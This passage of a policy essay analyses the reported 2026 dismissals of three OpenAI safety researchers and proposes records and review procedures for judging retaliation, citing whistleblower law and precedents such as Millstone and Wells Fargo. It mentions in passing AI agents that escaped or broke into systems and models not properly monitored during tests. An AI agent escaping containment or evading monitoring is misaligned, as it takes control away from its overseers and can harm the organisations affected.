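OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company found that their Signal chats with him had disappearing messages switched on.

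The three say they received different reasons for their dismissals. The table combines their posts on X, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), with the fuller explanations in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
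| Korbak | How he communicated with METR. He says OpenAI told him this aloud, without details, and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
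| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

In the letter, they also deny being The Information's source. They say the article damaged their attempt to get AI companies to agree to limits on models that people cannot monitor. This makes it less likely that they were the source, but doesn't rule it out, since a person can leak something and later regret how the press uses it. They add that colleagues were repeating a rumour about a shared board-level memo, an allegation that OpenAI had never put to them.

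### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News reported this reply, which ABC News also quotes.

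In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that each of the three employees had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In this second statement, OpenAI seems to accept that the work with the evaluator was part of the problem.

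These statements are compatible with each other, so they are not yet the kind of shifting explanation that suggests pretext. They are harder to reconcile with Korbak's account that the only reason OpenAI gave him at the exit meeting was his contact with METR. If he is right, OpenAI cited the other violations only later. It may have kept the meeting short on legal advice, or it may have looked for stronger reasons once the dismissals became controversial. A written record from before the meeting would show whether OpenAI already had those other reasons.

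The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That agreement seems to conflict with dismissing them for violating clear policies. OpenAI could answer that its rules on model designs and executives' email were clear, even if its rules on evaluators were not.

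The House letter, led by Representative Greg Casar, contains 11 sets of questions, including what the three shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. The lawmakers also ask whether the company has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. According to Constantin, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If any of the three gave that warning, it would be better evidence of a retaliatory motive than their contact with METR, because the warning criticised the company's own decisions.

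### The phones and the Signal chats

California normally forbids employers to ask for access to employees' personal messages, but section 980 of its Labor Code lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI's requests may therefore have been lawful, but whether they suggest retaliation depends on how the company chose whose phones to inspect. If it asked everyone who had seen the Astra design, the inspections look like an ordinary search for a leaker. The *Journal*, as summarised by Free Press Journal, describes the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI for models that people can monitor. If the company inspected only campaigners' phones, finding violations only among them would mean little.

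The disappearing messages are weak evidence that anyone leaked. People who work on security often use them out of habit. If 90 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of safety researchers who leak nothing used them, finding them would multiply the odds of a leak by only 1.5. If the other evidence put the chance of a leak at one in five, finding them would raise it to about 27 per cent.

Using disappearing messages might still be misconduct. If OpenAI had told employees to keep records of work conversations with outsiders, using them would break that rule whatever the messages contained. It would also leave the company unable to find out what confidential information it had lost. But OpenAI would need to show that it had such a rule and enforced it against people who weren't dissenters.

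### Whether an invited assessor counts as an outsider

Bullock's view covers private third parties in general, but OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to work with it. The invitation probably doesn't change who can receive a protected disclosure under section 1102.5, because METR is not a government body and its staff are not Korbak's supervisors or colleagues.

British law is more helpful here because section 43C of the Employment Rights Act treats a worker's disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if it was made under a procedure the employer has authorised. An evaluator in London whose company told her to answer an auditor's questions would have a good argument that her answers qualified. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company use an outside firm to run its internal reporting channel, but an auditor investigating one incident is not necessarily part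 of that channel.

Even in California, whether there was any misconduct depends partly on the invitation. OpenAI can hardly dismiss Korbak for giving METR information that it had authorised him to give. It is harder to judge what else he may have told METR. An investigator trying to understand how the agents escaped might ask about the design of the company's network, and the employee would have to decide quickly whether the question was within the investigation's scope. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Sharing that information could have been a serious leak, or it could have been exactly what an investigator of the break-in needed.

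The chats with Greenblatt raise the same problem. His employer, Redwood, was also part of the investigation, so OpenAI may have authorised some conversations with him. But inviting Redwood would not have allowed OpenAI's staff to discuss every company secret with him. A conversation about how the agents broke in would be easier to defend than one about the design of an unreleased model.

The three might have a legal claim even if no law protected their contact with outsiders. They could argue that OpenAI dismissed them for concerns they had raised with executives. They would have to show that section 1102.5 or SB 53 covered those concerns, and general campaigning for monitorable models might not qualify. They could also rely on the rule that protects employees whose employer fears they may go to the government. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week of the dismissals, as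 part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. No published evidence connects the subpoena to the dismissals, but this claim would be stronger if messages showed that executives worried about what the three might tell the attorney general.

It would make sense for American law to adopt the British rule and treat a disclosure to an invited assessor as internal if the disclosure falls within the assessor's task. The company chose the recipient and can require confidentiality from it. Without that protection, the employees who know most about an incident have good reason to tell the assessor as little as possible.

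### The case for strict secrecy

An AI company has reasons to enforce confidentiality even against employees with good intentions. The design of a leading model is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Details of a break-in can show attackers which weaknesses to try, and may expose organisations that the company's agents have harmed. An employee who confides in an outside researcher cannot control whom the researcher tells or how securely the researcher keeps their phone.

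In 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued more broadly against *A Right to Warn*, which had asked companies not to punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In a response reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Achiam objected that safety staff could then disclose secrets on their own judgement, which "can be outright dangerous". He said AI companies had long let employees warn about AI in public on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. He thought safety staff would damage the trust that made open discussion possible if they broke that understanding.

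This is a good argument for a strict rule, consistently enforced. A company that forgave every sincerely motivated leak would have to judge its employees' sincerity, and a spy could also claim to be worried about safety. But the argument depends on employees knowing what is allowed. It is much weaker if managers routinely allowed conversations that the written policy forbade, and the company began enforcing the policy only after its staff became inconvenient.

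The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold details from the people it dismissed. Korbak already knows whatever he told METR. OpenAI could have sent him a confidential letter listing the dates and subjects of the conversations, and let him respond before it made a decision. It has good reasons not to publish those details, but those reasons don't prevent it from sharing them with an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep them secret.

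### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Two years earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, along with Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear at the time what the two were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his account on a podcast, which thezvi summarises.

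Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies, especially China's. After a serious security incident he gave it to the board, and HR formally warned him for doing so. A team then went through his communications. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He says OpenAI pointed to one line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. It also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document.

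He says that OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the security memo. If that is accurate, he has direct evidence of motive, which claimants almost never have. Even if sharing the document was a real breach, he would have received only a warning without the memo. The law might still not have helped him, because a report of weak security does not necessarily disclose a violation. S. 1792's provision on security lapses would cover some of these reports.

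Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing documents and followed OpenAI's norms. This could mean that the company uses leak investigations to get rid of dissenters, or that safety researchers repeatedly underestimate what it considers secret. Neither case is good evidence about the other unless we know how many OpenAI employees who had raised no concerns were also dismissed for leaks. None of the three employees dismissed in 2026 reports being told that a protected disclosure had affected their punishment.

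### Facts that would decide between the accounts

| Question | Answer that would support OpenAI | Answer that would support the three |
|---|---|---|
| What did they share? | Model designs or infrastructure details that the investigation did not need | Material that OpenAI had cleared, or that contained no secrets |
| What did the written rule require? | Specific approval, under a policy in force at the time | No approval, or a policy that OpenAI wrote after the conversations |
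| What did people normally do? | Employees asked before sharing similar material, and managers sometimes refused | Managers knew about similar conversations and joined in |
| Who else did it? | Few or no others, after a search that covered more than dissenters | Other staff on the Hugging Face investigation or similar projects |
| How did OpenAI treat them? | It dismissed people for similar breaches who had raised no concerns | It warned them, or did nothing |

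OpenAI holds most of this evidence, but METR and Redwood should have copies of the documents they received, and their staff could describe the conversations. Greenblatt could say what the missing Signal messages were about, although he might have his own reasons to protect the three. A reviewer could compare these accounts with OpenAI's without publishing any secrets.

The answers may differ between the three. Wang's dismissal is the easiest to separate from safety dissent, since reading an executive's email is not a way of raising a concern. It should also be the easiest to check, because email logs would show how many sensitive messages she opened and when, and IT records would show whether she had already asked for her access to be removed. If she opened one by accident and reported it within minutes, dismissal was remarkably harsh, and OpenAI would need to explain why. If she opened many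 over several weeks, her account would be false on an important point and OpenAI would have an ordinary reason to dismiss her. Neither result would show whether Korbak told METR too much.

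## Records that let an outsider test a dismissal

Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing about why it dismissed him. A company that wants outsiders to believe its reasons should write them down before anyone challenges them. Someone reviewing the evaluator's dismissal would have to answer these questions:

- What did she warn about, when, and who read the warning?
- Who first proposed dismissing her, when, and for what reason?
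- Is that reason true, and did the manager believe it?
- Who else influenced the decision, and what did they know about her message?
- How did the company treat other people who did the same thing?
- Can she and her former colleagues speak freely to the reviewer?

Nine records would answer most of them.

| Record | What it can prove | When to make it | Who should hold it | How someone could game it |
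|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern register, a dated log of safety concerns | Who raised a concern, who received it and what they did | Within days of the concern | A compliance officer who reports to a board committee | Managers log a warning as a "disagreement about method"; employees log trivia for protection |
| Decision record | The reason, evidence and alternatives at the time | Before the dismissal | Personnel department, with a locked copy for the board committee | The manager chooses the person first and the reason afterwards |
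| List of people consulted | Who influenced the decision and knew of the concern | Before the dismissal, with each person confirming their own entry | Kept with the decision record | People settle the matter by phone and leave a name off |
| Performance reviews with edit history | Whether criticism began before the concern | On the normal review dates | A system in which managers cannot delete old versions | Managers draft elsewhere and paste in the final text |
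| Investigation file | What started the inquiry, what the investigator checked, and the employee's reply | During the inquiry | An investigator outside the manager's chain of command | The investigator stops at the first damaging fact |
| Discipline data by rule and outcome | How the company treated similar breaches | At each decision, including a decision to do nothing | Personnel department | Managers leave out breaches that they forgave |
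| Access logs | Which account opened or sent a file | Automatically | Security team, with a copy that its staff cannot alter | Security staff search only dissenters, or let the logs expire |
| Layoff criteria | Why the company chose these people | Before anyone proposes names | Personnel and finance departments | Managers write criteria to fit the names |
| Exit agreements | Whether the company restricted what leavers can say | At departure | Legal department | The company puts the restriction in a separate equity document |

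The concern register is hard to keep complete. The evaluator wrote to her manager and the head of research, so a register that listed only hotline reports would omit her message. Managers should have to forward such messages, and employees should be able to make their own entries and keep a dated receipt. To keep out routine test results, the company could log only messages in which an employee calls a system or practice unsafe and asks someone to act.

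Disciplinary records have a similar gap, because managers rarely document misconduct they forgive. A reviewer can identify late work from delivery dates, but may never learn of a leak that a manager ignored.

Access logs show what an account did, but not who was using it or why. In the version of the case where an automated job sent the evaluator's files to a contractor, the accusation would be false even though the log was accurate. A log could also confirm when Jasmine Wang opened the executive's email, but not whether she did so by accident. Companies should also log the security team's own searches, which would show whether someone went through the evaluator's files before any alert gave them a reason to investigate.

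### Early records and false paper trails

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave a statement two days after a crash and died before the trial. The railway wanted to use the statement, but the US Supreme Court refused to treat it as an ordinary business record because such reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading".

If the evaluator's manager wrote a note about her lateness three months before she sent her message, the note cannot be a reaction to the message. A note written the month after her message might be, and one written after her lawyer's first letter is little more than the company's argument.

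A paper trail can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. In *Hamilton v. General Electric* (2009), a factory worker said his supervisors began watching him more closely after he filed an age discrimination complaint. The company dismissed him within three months, citing his conduct. The Sixth Circuit let his retaliation claim proceed because an employer can't escape liability by waiting for a legitimate reason to dismiss someone and using it to hide retaliation.

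Suppose the evaluator's manager wrote eleven notes about her in the seven weeks after her message, none in the six months before it, and none about anyone else. Even if every note were accurate, the pattern would suggest that the manager was building a case. But the manager may have an innocent explanation, because personnel departments often tell managers to start taking notes once a dispute looks likely. A reviewer should check whether the manager asked for that advice before or after the message, and whether other managers received the same advice about employees who had raised no concern.

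To prevent backdating, a company can compute a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record, and send the hash to an outside party the same day. The hash can later prove that the record existed in that form on that date, but not that its contents were true.

In California, a company may need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee even if she had not raised concerns. A detailed record from before the dismissal is among the best evidence it could have. Some employment lawyers would advise an at-will employer to write as little as possible, because a frank record can help the employee. That advice makes some sense where she has to prove that raising concerns was a but-for cause of her dismissal, but it is risky in California.

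### Deleted and disappearing messages

American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. Laura Zubulake, who sold shares for UBS, complained of sex discrimination and lost her job in 2001. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the judge found that the duty began about four months before she filed her charge, because the people around her already expected a lawsuit. UBS employees had deleted relevant emails, and the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing emails would have hurt UBS's case. The jury awarded her about $29 million in 2005.

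Federal courts have been stricter about that inference since 2015. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic evidence in three steps:

1. The employee shows that the company should have kept the material, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace it.
2. If the loss harms her case, the judge can order a remedy no greater than necessary, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
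3. The judge can tell jurors that they may or must presume the material was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if the company intended to deprive her of the evidence.

A careless company can therefore lose the evaluator's best evidence without facing the inference. California's Evidence Code lets jurors in state court consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence, but in *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998) the state's Supreme Court refused to let people sue an opponent separately for destroying it.

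The same duty covers disappearing messages. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), a federal judge allowed an unfavourable inference against business owners who had moved to Signal and switched on automatic deletion soon after learning that the government was investigating them. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours, even though it was already in litigation. The judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

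If the evaluator's company had for years deleted all chats after 30 days, a missing chat would be weak evidence of a cover-up, unless the company kept deleting chats after it should have expected her claim. A missing chat would be stronger evidence if her manager had turned on deletion the day after her message. The duty to preserve records also applies to her once she expects to sue.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) lists "using non-approved communication channels" and failing to keep records under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve them) as examples of misconduct. OpenAI therefore had a written basis for objecting to work conversations on Signal before it inspected the three employees' phones. But the policy does not identify the approved channels, so OpenAI would still need to show that employees knew Signal was not one of them.

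### What the law already requires

Most American retention rules require employers to keep the personnel records they have, but not to create useful ones. A federal discrimination regulation requires employers to keep personnel records for a year after making them or after the personnel action, whichever is later. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep every relevant record until the case ends, including records about employees in similar positions. A complaint about AI safety retaliation alone would not trigger that duty, although the general duty to preserve evidence might apply.

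California's discrimination law requires employers to keep personnel records for four years. Section 1198.5 of the state's Labor Code lets current and former employees inspect and copy records about their performance or any grievance concerning them, normally within 30 days of asking. This right is suspended while the employee is suing over a personnel matter, so the evaluator should ask for the records before the employee files suit.

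SB 53 adds the anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to officers and directors described earlier. Under the text on FindLaw, the quarterly reports have to cover only what arrives through that channel, so if the evaluator wrote directly to her manager, the board might never see her message. SB 53 also doesn't require the company to record what later happened to people who raised concerns, or to keep the reports for any set period. The quarterly reports are still some evidence of what officers knew, because an officer who received one can hardly deny knowing about the concern, even if the report didn't name the person who raised it.

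British financial regulation has more detailed rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires larger banks and insurers to keep records of whistleblowers' concerns, how the firm treated them and the outcome, according to the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*. The firm must also:

- report to its governing body at least once a year on how well its whistleblowing system works, without revealing who used it;
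- promptly tell the FCA whenever it contests a whistleblower's retaliation claim at a tribunal and loses;
- appoint a senior "whistleblowers' champion", whom the FCA expects to be a non-executive director, to oversee the system's independence;
- state in every settlement agreement that the worker can still make protected disclosures, and never ask a worker to promise that they have made none.

A bank that settles before judgment has no loss to report under the tribunal rule. The FCA also does not require a bank to record its decision when it dismisses a whistleblower. A simple addition would be an annual list for the board showing whether each person who raised a concern still works at the company a year later and, if not, why they left. The list would show the board which files to read, though it could not prove retaliation.

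### What AI companies promise

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is the most comprehensive that any frontier company has published, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Under the policy, OpenAI's compliance team tracks each concern it receives. For reports of misconduct, the company aims to reply within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. It may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation.

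OpenAI handles safety concerns through a separate process that has no deadlines and that it says is not a formal investigation. The policy encourages employees to raise these concerns in ordinary work discussions first. This makes sense for solving technical problems, but it means the compliance team might never log a message like the evaluator's. The policy's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That is fair if the feedback is honest, but a retaliating manager would describe their actions the same way.

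AIWI found no commitment in the policy to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports, although OpenAI may provide them in practice. AIWI also found nothing in the policy about measuring how well the system works.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous AI capabilities, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the executive responsible for that framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic promises monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first for a frontier AI company, but it has not said what it will measure. AIWI suggests tracking the number of reports, how many people stay anonymous and how many suffer retaliation.

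Companies also described their policies in a survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025):

| Company | Deadlines for handling reports | Written procedure for investigating retaliation | Contract terms that could deter safety disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None then; later added some for misconduct reports | Listed only penalties for retaliators | Limits on public disclosure |
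| Anthropic | No answer | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | Yes | Limits on public disclosure |
| xAI | None | None | No answer |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders cannot check the policies that remain private. A separate assessment, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google average scores of just under 5 each, although individual items scored as high as 10. Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Those scores predate the policies that Anthropic published in December 2025 and OpenAI in January 2026.

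### Anonymity, privilege, privacy and secrets

Anonymity makes retaliation harder to carry out but also harder to prove. If the evaluator had used an anonymous hotline, the company could say that nobody knew she was the author. A receipt from an outside hotline operator would let her prove later that she wrote the report. She would need other evidence, such as messages speculating about the author, to show that her manager had guessed it was her.

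Companies should also record any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to find out who had written an anonymous letter.

Legal privilege can keep all the evidence from an outsider. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, though not the underlying facts. A company might therefore route every discussion of a dismissal through a lawyer. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy contains no assurance against using privilege this way. The manager should write the decision record as an ordinary business document and keep legal advice in a separate file.

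In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court said that an employer cannot defend itself by citing an adequate investigation and then withhold that investigation as privileged. Directors can normally read the company's legal advice without ending the privilege, because they act for the client. Giving that advice to a regulator is riskier, because the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can no longer withhold them from others as privileged. The company can avoid that risk by giving the regulator a separate factual record.

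Discipline data raises a privacy problem because it describes colleagues who have no part in the dispute. Replacing names with numbers works for a company of thousands, but in a team of eight everyone will know who "Evaluator 3" is. The board could receive totals while a reviewer with a duty of confidentiality reads the files. To protect trade secrets, a decision record can give a file's number, its sensitivity level and the rule the employee allegedly broke, without repeating the file's contents.

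### A decision record for the evaluator

The record below is for the version of the invented case in which the manager blames late reports. The company has filled it in truthfully, including the facts that count against the company. A personnel director who read it carefully would have had good reason to stop the dismissal.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Dismiss a model evaluator on 6 July |
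| Author and date | Her manager, 3 July; personnel department locked the record the same day |
| First proposal | Manager to head of research, 1 June; no earlier proposal found |
| Reason | Three late test reports in the six months before the launch |
| Supporting evidence | Reports arrived two days late in January, three in March and four in April |
| Contrary evidence | Manager had approved the January and March delays; April review mentioned lateness but rated her work "good"; no formal warning |
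| Employee's reply | 2 July: a broken test system caused the April delay; she believes the real reason is her message of 18 May |
| Safety concerns in the past year | 18 May: told her manager and the head of research that the launch was unsafe because tests were unfinished |
| People consulted and what they knew | Manager: received the message and was responsible for the launch. Head of research: received the message and supported dismissal. Personnel director: learned of the message from the concern register on 2 July |
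| Comparable cases | Four other evaluators under this manager each delivered at least three late reports in two years. None had objected to a launch. One received a written warning; the manager took no action against the other three |
| Alternatives | Written warning or closer deadlines. Manager rejected both because they "would not restore trust", but named no act that had damaged it apart from the late reports |
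| Would the manager have dismissed her without the message? | Manager: yes. Evidence: none beyond the late reports |
| Documents preserved | Manager's and head of research's messages since 1 January; all drafts of the April review; delivery dates for the whole team |
| Decision | Personnel director approved dismissal on 3 July. The draft letter gives the reason as "loss of trust" and omits the late reports |

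## How a board or regulator could review dismissals

In the invented case, the personnel director had a truthful record showing how weak the manager's reason was, and approved the dismissal anyway. Records help only if someone who does not answer to the manager reads them and can act on them. A reviewer could examine them before a dismissal takes effect, after an employee complains, or periodically for everyone who has left. There are precedents at American nuclear plants, the US labour department and the bank Wells Fargo.

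### Checking dismissals in advance at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, forbids operators and their contractors to punish an employee for raising a safety concern with the company or the government (10 CFR 50.7). An employee who has raised a concern can still be dismissed for a legitimate reason. If an operator breaks the rule, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence. An employee who wants her job back has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

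Some operators try to catch retaliation earlier by having a panel of senior managers, called an executive review board, check proposed discipline. The panel asks whether the employee has raised concerns, whether the people proposing the discipline knew about them, and how the company has punished others for the same thing. NRC guidance from 2005 recommends that senior managers make this kind of check. It also recommends that they consider how even a justified dismissal will look to the employee's colleagues, who may mistake it for retaliation and stop reporting problems.

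In a 1996 policy statement, the NRC also suggested a "holding period" for disputed cases, in which the company keeps paying the employee while someone reviews the facts again. With such a period, an AI company that suspected an employee of leaking could cut off her access to models within the hour and still take two weeks to decide whether to dismiss her.

### Independent oversight at Millstone

The operator of Millstone, a three-reactor nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had known for years that employees feared retaliation. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), company studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, but the company had not acted effectively on the studies' recommendations. Employees were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which concluded that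 the company's own system was not resolving them. Employees also believed that managers who retaliated were not properly disciplined.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to begin carrying out a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation before it restarted any of the reactors, which were all shut down. The company also had to hire an independent overseer on these terms:

- The NRC approved the overseer and its work plan. None of its staff could have had a direct role in the activities they were overseeing.
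- The overseer had free access to the site.
- It audited the company's investigations of alleged retaliation, investigated cases itself where necessary, and surveyed employees.
- It reported at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not tone down a report before the regulator saw it.
- The company had to respond to every recommendation.

The company hired Little Harbor Consultants under a contract that barred the firm from working for the plant's owner for 12 months after the oversight ended. Travers (1999) explained in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the ban was meant to keep the firm from writing flattering reports in the hope of more business. As the oversight neared its end, the company proposed dropping the ban so that it could keep using the firm. The NRC's staff did not object, because they considered the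 consultants suitably critical and some local people wanted them to stay. But if the parties can waive such a ban, future overseers have less reason to ignore the prospect of more work.

Millstone also set up an executive review board, trained its managers, added staff to handle concerns and created a panel of employees to monitor the programme. According to Travers, surveys and interviews indicated by the end of 1998 that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns. Most of those who had used the concerns programme said they would use it again, and allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months. One reactor restarted in July 1998. According to a later NRC meeting transcript, the NRC lifted the order in early 1999 on condition that the consultants kept auditing the plant, and it continued its own inspections.

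These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the review board contributed. Allegations can also fall because people are too frightened to make them, although the surveys suggest that did not happen here. The oversight also did not prevent every dispute. In the summer of 1997 the company was accused of retaliating against people working on the plant's valves, and the NRC had still not finished its enforcement case in January 1999.

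Millstone's owner also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Repair costs and lost revenue during the shutdown nearly bankrupted it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). The NRC also fined it $2.1 million for the plant's safety problems, a record at the time. An AI company could adopt Millstone's procedures, but no American regulator could keep the company's models switched off until employees felt safe to speak.

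### The objection that advance review produces better pretexts

An executive review board might teach managers to retaliate more carefully. A manager who knows the board's questions can start a file early, keep the safety dispute out of it and pick a rule the employee broke. If the board sends the evaluator's case back in June for lack of evidence, her manager could return in August with evidence of two more reports that she did submit late. The board's approval would then help the company in court, because its lawyers could say that several senior people had checked the decision.

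Lawyers and personnel staff can already coach managers in private on how to justify a dismissal. The company can limit coaching during the review by locking the manager's first written proposal before anyone comments on it, and by letting board members ask questions but not suggest wording. If the reason later changes, both versions remain on file. The manager's reason must also fit facts outside the manager's control, such as how the company treated other evaluators whose work was late.

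Advance review works badly when a manager who wants to retaliate waits for the employee to make a real mistake. The board can ask who went looking for the mistake and when, but it may not get a truthful answer. Courts should therefore give the board's approval little weight if the board relied on the manager's account. In *Staub*, the head of personnel's review of the employee's file did not by itself protect the hospital.

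Directors can also check whether the board affects decisions by counting the proposals it received, changed and rejected, and those that managers withdrew. If it approved all 60 proposals in two years and managers withdrew none, it probably added only paperwork. Advance review is still worth having despite these weaknesses, because it is the only one of the three that can stop a retaliatory dismissal before the employee loses her income and access to her work. Different people should handle any later complaint, since the board would otherwise be judging its own decision.

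### Investigation after a complaint

The US labour department's procedure is the most detailed public model for investigating a dismissal after the event. OSHA, which runs it, still lists its 2022 manual as current in OSHA's *Policy Documents*. The manual and a summary by a law firm that represents employers, Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, describe these steps:

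1. OSHA screens the complaint. It checks whether a statute applies, whether the employee met the deadline, and whether her allegations would amount to retaliation if they were true.
2. OSHA notifies the employer, asks for a written explanation and tells it to keep all evidence, including emails, notes and video.
3. The employee sees the employer's explanation and can rebut it. Each side is asked to send the other whatever it submits.
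4. A neutral investigator reads the documents and interviews the employee, managers and other witnesses.
5. The investigator tests the employer's reason. Did the misconduct happen and, if not, did the employer sincerely believe it had? What did the employer do when it first found out? Did it follow its own disciplinary procedure, and did it punish other people as severely?
6. The investigator writes a report and a supervisor reviews it. The question at this stage is whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, which takes somewhat less evidence than a trial.

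Under Sarbanes-Oxley and similar laws, OSHA can order a remedy itself, and either side can then ask for a full hearing. Under the general workplace-safety law, OSHA instead refers strong cases to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue.

OSHA rarely upholds a complaint. The table uses outcome figures from OSHA for the US government's fiscal years.

| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
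|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| The parties settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| The employee withdrew | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| The employee took the case to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

The figure of one complaint in 160 doesn't show how many were justified. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for employees, and employers have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, though some pay to be rid of a weak claim. OSHA also dismisses complaints that are late or that no statute covers, whatever the employer's motive. A settlement may compensate the employee, but it usually leaves her colleagues and the company's directors without a finding about why the manager dismissed her. A board should therefore review the cases its company settles as well as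 those it loses.

Investigations are also slow. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA reported that pending cases were 151 days old on average in 2025, after special teams had cleared many of the oldest. It received 14,125 complaints that year and opened cases on 3,352. Its whistleblower staff had fallen from 145 in 2023 to 114. The agency also planned to require recorded interviews. The same rule would be useful for companies, because a recording shows whether the investigator suggested the answers.

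Most AI safety complaints would fail at the screening stage today, because none of OSHA's 25 statutes is about AI. S. 1792 would send AI workers' complaints to the Department of Labor, but OSHA may not handle them. The department proposed moving every whistleblower statute except the general workplace-safety law to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the 114 staff. Richard Miller, a former Democratic congressional aide, predicted that the transferred cases were "going to rot" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*, 2026).

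### Going back over past dismissals at Wells Fargo

Complaints can take years to produce a remedy. In July 2017, OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a branch manager it had dismissed in September 2011 and pay $577,500 (OSHA, 2017). She had reported that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank disagreed with the findings and said it would ask for a full hearing, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

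The public had learned that Wells Fargo employees opened millions of unauthorized accounts to meet sales targets. Former employees said the bank had dismissed them for reporting this to its ethics line, a confidential internal hotline. The bank responded by reviewing five years of calls, as CBS 58's *Wells Fargo Admits to Signs of Worker Retaliation* reported. It hired an outside party to examine every dismissal that came within 12 months of the employee's call. It also looked into claims from former employees who had spoken to the press or contacted the bank.

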